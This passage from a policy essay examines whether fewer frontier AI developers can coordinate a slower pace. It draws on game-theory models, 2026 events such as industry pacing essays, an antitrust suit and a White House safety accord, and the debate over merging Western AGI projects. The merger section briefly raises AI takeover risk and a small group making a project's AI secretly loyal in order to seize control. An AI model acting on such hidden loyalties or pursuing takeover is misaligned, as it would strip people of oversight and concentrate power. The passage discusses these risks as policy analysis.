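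Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could work inside the companies and report on unreleased models. In the table's second row, these reports could determine whether pacing is possible, because leading developers often wait months to release their best models. In the bottom row, the reports would not affect whether pacing can last.

The model has only two firms, so it cannot show how much harder pacing gets with three or five. It also requires the leader to make an unusual concession by slowing down and letting the follower catch up.

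### When a firm cannot see its rival stop

*Racing to Ruin*, which Fudenberg and Koh published two months earlier, models firms that can stop permanently but can't adjust their speed. Firms keep earning money from the technology they have already built, and only further progress is dangerous. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither ever goes beyond a certain level of technology. A firm that stops at that level knows its rival will see this and then prefer to stop too.

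That argument works for any number of firms. The last firm still going would choose to stop, so the one before it can safely stop too, and so on back to the first. If every firm could see everything the others did, ten firms could therefore stop as reliably as two.

The result changes if news of a stop arrives late. When the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, because a firm that stops cannot count on its rival finding out in time. In that equilibrium, disaster is certain to happen eventually. When the delay is shorter, both firms always stop eventually, but each wants to stop second and waits for proof that the other has stopped. They therefore go too far, by at most an amount roughly proportional to the average delay.

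Trust matters as well as visibility. A firm may suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever the danger. If this suspicion is strong, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is moderate, the firms might stop at once or race forever. If it is weak, two sensible firms are very unlikely to race forever. When suspicion is moderate, better monitoring can do harm, because a firm that expects to find out quickly if its rival stops is more tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

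The number of groups probably matters mainly because it affects how far each laboratory can trust all its rivals to stop. If a laboratory is 90% sure that each rival will stop, and the rivals decide independently, it can be only 66% sure that four rivals will all stop and 39% sure that nine will. This calculation extends a model with two firms, so it indicates only the direction of the effect.

### A pact between a leader and a follower

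A leader could also offer a follower something in return for staying out of the race. In a preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled a pact in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. They compare it to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that gave up nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear power. Only nine of the roughly 40 countries that could build nuclear weapons have done so, although protection by nuclear-armed allies also contributed to this.

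The leader could not simply pay the follower to stop racing. If the leader paid a lump sum, the follower could take the money and keep racing. If the leader paid in instalments, it would stop paying once it was so far ahead that the follower could no longer threaten it. The follower would foresee this and refuse the deal. Shared technology keeps the follower close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing.

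When the rewards for being first are high, the pact works only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too small nor too large. A follower that is almost level has a good chance of winning and will not give it up for a share of the leader's discoveries, while one that is far behind poses no threat, so the leader has no need to share. If the everyday benefits of AI research are low enough, a large gap is not an obstacle, because a distant follower has little reason to compete. Stafford and Trager found that the pact can survive even if neither side can perfectly check what the other is doing.

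The pace of progress therefore affects whether such a deal is possible. A sudden jump could leave the follower too far behind to bargain. If progress is gradual, the leading companies may be too close together for any of them to accept second place. The best Chinese developers, about seven months behind, might be at a suitable distance, but the model does not include an estimate of the right gap in months. American policy has so far moved away from such a deal, since export controls withhold technology from China without offering anything in return.

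More followers would complicate the pact. A leader that shares discoveries with four followers has to satisfy the one with the best chance of winning, and any of them could pass the discoveries on to others.

### The attempts of 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. He wrote that progress would "still seem fast". At Davos in January, he had supported a slowdown in principle but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. He changed his mind partly because of how fast AI had been advancing since the summer.

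Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support, so the heads of four leading AI developers had publicly backed a slower pace. This would be much harder to imagine with forty developers. But the four had not agreed on how much to slow down or who would check that they did.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A rule that slowed every company equally would preserve Anthropic's lead, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model the leader has to give up its lead. Other critics, including the investor Ben Horowitz, have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies. Both objections are good reasons to want somebody other than the leaders to write the rules, though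 neither shows that a slowdown would be unsafe.

On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the executives' public support for a slowdown was an unlawful agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

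A small number of companies can more easily agree on safety, but also on higher prices or worse products, which is partly why antitrust law exists. American antitrust law generally forbids agreements, but not independent decisions that happen to match. The kind of pacing that Fudenberg and Koh describe might therefore be lawful if each company only watched its rivals and responded. But companies that can't talk to one another will find it harder to build the trust that Fudenberg and Koh's models depend on. A law that set the pace for every company would avoid this problem.

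On September 29, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Nvidia. The accord is broader than its title suggests, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). The six companies include every likely member of the leading tier.

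Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four duties in the two-page text:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and tries to make sure they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
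4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the whole process.

None of these duties limits how fast a company may develop AI. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding. Basu sums up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Gan estimates that the accord leaves the pace of development unchanged.

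The accord could still make it a little easier for the companies to agree on a slower pace later. They agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they will need auditors who understand their systems. But each company's auditors report to its own board, so rivals learn nothing from them about how far ahead the company is. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, information can support a slower pace only if it reaches the rival.

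Anthropic has also acted alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation and described voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them. He disclosed that the company had delayed training, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Delaying training is a bigger sacrifice than signing a statement, so it is better evidence that Anthropic means what it says. It does not establish that others will follow, since a company in the lead can absorb a delay that its rivals cannot.

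These events only partly support the argument that fewer groups can coordinate more easily. Six executives were few enough to sign one document on one day, but it contains no request for any of them to slow down.

### Groups outside a pact

A slowdown among the leaders gives everyone else a chance to catch up. If members of a pact advance at a speed *v* and an outsider advances at a speed *u*, an outsider that is *L* months behind draws level after

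*L*/(*u* − *v*) months.

Suppose the pact's members halve their speed and a developer outside it, seven months behind, does not slow down. The outsider catches up after 14 months. The members then have to let it take the lead or abandon the pact, and if they expect this from the start, they may never slow down.

An outsider might not be able to maintain its previous pace, because followers learn from the leaders' papers and released models. At three quarters of that pace, it would need 28 months to catch up. A pact would last longer still if its members stopped selling access to their strongest models, though they would lose revenue.

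The largest gap in any American pact is that it would leave out China. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that he did so despite progress at a summit with President Xi Jinping. If Rendall and colleagues are right that China is not racing towards superintelligence, Chinese developers might not advance far enough to end an American slowdown. But an American company could not be sure of that, and in *Racing to Ruin* strong suspicion is enough to keep both sides racing.

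A successful pact could also attract new groups. In the earlier calculation that combined the raffle contest with Gan's model, only four groups entered because of the risk of catastrophe. Under a common pace, the risk is much lower and seven would enter, even though they would wait another four and a half years for the prize. Newcomers would do no harm if the rule applied to them too, but a voluntary deal among named companies would not bind them.

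Founders who distrust the pact's members would have another reason to start a rival, as some did when they left OpenAI. A rival would still need chips, so a government could enforce a pace within its borders by controlling who may buy or rent very large numbers of them. It would have much less control over a country that makes its own chips.

### One Western project or several

Merging several groups into one may be the surest way to coordinate them. Forethought concluded that merging Western AGI development into one project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Its researchers were very uncertain about this, but thought that nobody should be confident a merger would help.

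A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much, since regulation could also restrain them if they stayed separate. Competition can even improve safety, which people in the field call a race to the top. Rivals have a reason to look for flaws in one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. They also gain from building safer products if customers can tell which products are safer.

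Amodei's essay is fairly strong evidence that a race to the top, in which companies compete on safety, is not enough. He writes that Anthropic had tried from the beginning to create such a race, but by September 2026 he had concluded that companies also needed to slow down.

The effect on competition with China is harder to predict. Pooling all Western chips could give the United States a longer lead, and the country could use part of that lead to work on safety. But a merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and less innovative, and China might merge its own developers in response. It might even try to slow the Americans down by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the chips. A government that had justified the merger as necessary to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause development when a pause mattered most.

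If there are several projects, experts at each could recognise and expose wrongdoing at the others. Competition also pushes companies to sell good AI cheaply and soon, which spreads its power more widely. A single project would lack both checks, and it would be closer to the government. Forethought worries that a small group could make the project's AI secretly loyal to them and use it to seize permanent control. The government could set up safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, but officials could reverse these policies once the project was powerful.

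A single project might be easier to protect from theft, since it would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them. But it would also be a more tempting target, so foreign spies would probably start earlier and try harder. Forethought therefore thinks merging projects is more likely to keep stolen models away from terrorists and small states than from China. The government could also require strong security at several companies and help pay for it.

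Forethought argues that high training costs reduce the number of projects but need not reduce it to one, contrary to the view that they make centralisation inevitable. If AGI would bring in more than twice what it costs to train, two projects could split the revenue and both make money. Forethought also suggests ways to stop a leader from getting too far ahead, such as making it sell rivals the weights of models that took a tenth of the computing, after adjusting for better methods.

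Supporters of a merger can reasonably reply that the conclusion of Forethought's researchers is sensitive to their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI. They put it below 10%, which they say is lower than many others' estimates. Suppose that a merger would remove a third of the risk of an AI takeover but add five percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. The merger is a mistake if the takeover risk is 9%, because it removes only three points, but it is clearly worthwhile if the risk is 50%, because it removes about 17.

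Supporters can also argue that Forethought was too hopeful in thinking it "pretty feasible" to regulate the harmful effects of racing between Western companies. Nearly two years later, the main agreement between those companies was voluntary and set no limit on speed. Anyone who expects regulation to stay that weak has more reason to favour a merger, which the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also supports.

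But weak regulation is a bad sign for a merger too. A government that cannot set a common pace for five companies may not be able to control one that has all their chips. Forethought thinks that how well either arrangement is run matters much more than which one is chosen.

### Changing the number or changing the rules

A common rule that a government can enforce looks more effective than a merger. In Gan's main example, a common pace reduces the risk of catastrophe far more than going from three racing laboratories to two. A rule also leaves several centres of power in place. Forethought suggests a rule that requires companies to get a central body's approval before they train a significantly more capable AI.

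The comparison is somewhat unfair to mergers because Gan assumes that everyone obeys the rule. In practice, inspectors would have to check each company, including its unreleased models. A merger could make that easier, so the two policies might work together. A government could also merge part of the work. Forethought describes a central project that would do only the initial training and safety testing, then share nearly state-of-the-art models with private companies to adapt and sell. No company would need to race to build the underlying model, but customers could still choose between companies' products.

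Limits on entry would do little about the current race. Three to five groups are enough to create most of the danger in Gan's example, and keeping out a sixth would not make them slow down. The limits would mainly help a later agreement last, by preventing new groups from developing outside it. Without such an agreement, they would protect the leaders' profits without requiring anything in return, which is roughly what critics of regulation fear. A limit that applied only to very large training runs would affect fewer start-ups, though officials would have to revise it as better methods made large runs unnecessary.

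The Harris School of Public Policy suggested adding a competitor, a cautious public project, to make the others more careful. A government would not need the companies' consent or an antitrust exemption, so it could start the project while negotiations on a common rule continue. To have any influence, the project would have to stay close to the frontier, where the fifth-largest developer was already using about $18 billion worth of chips at the end of 2025. It would also have to stay cautious, or it would only add another group to the race, but governments usually justify spending on that scale by promising to win.
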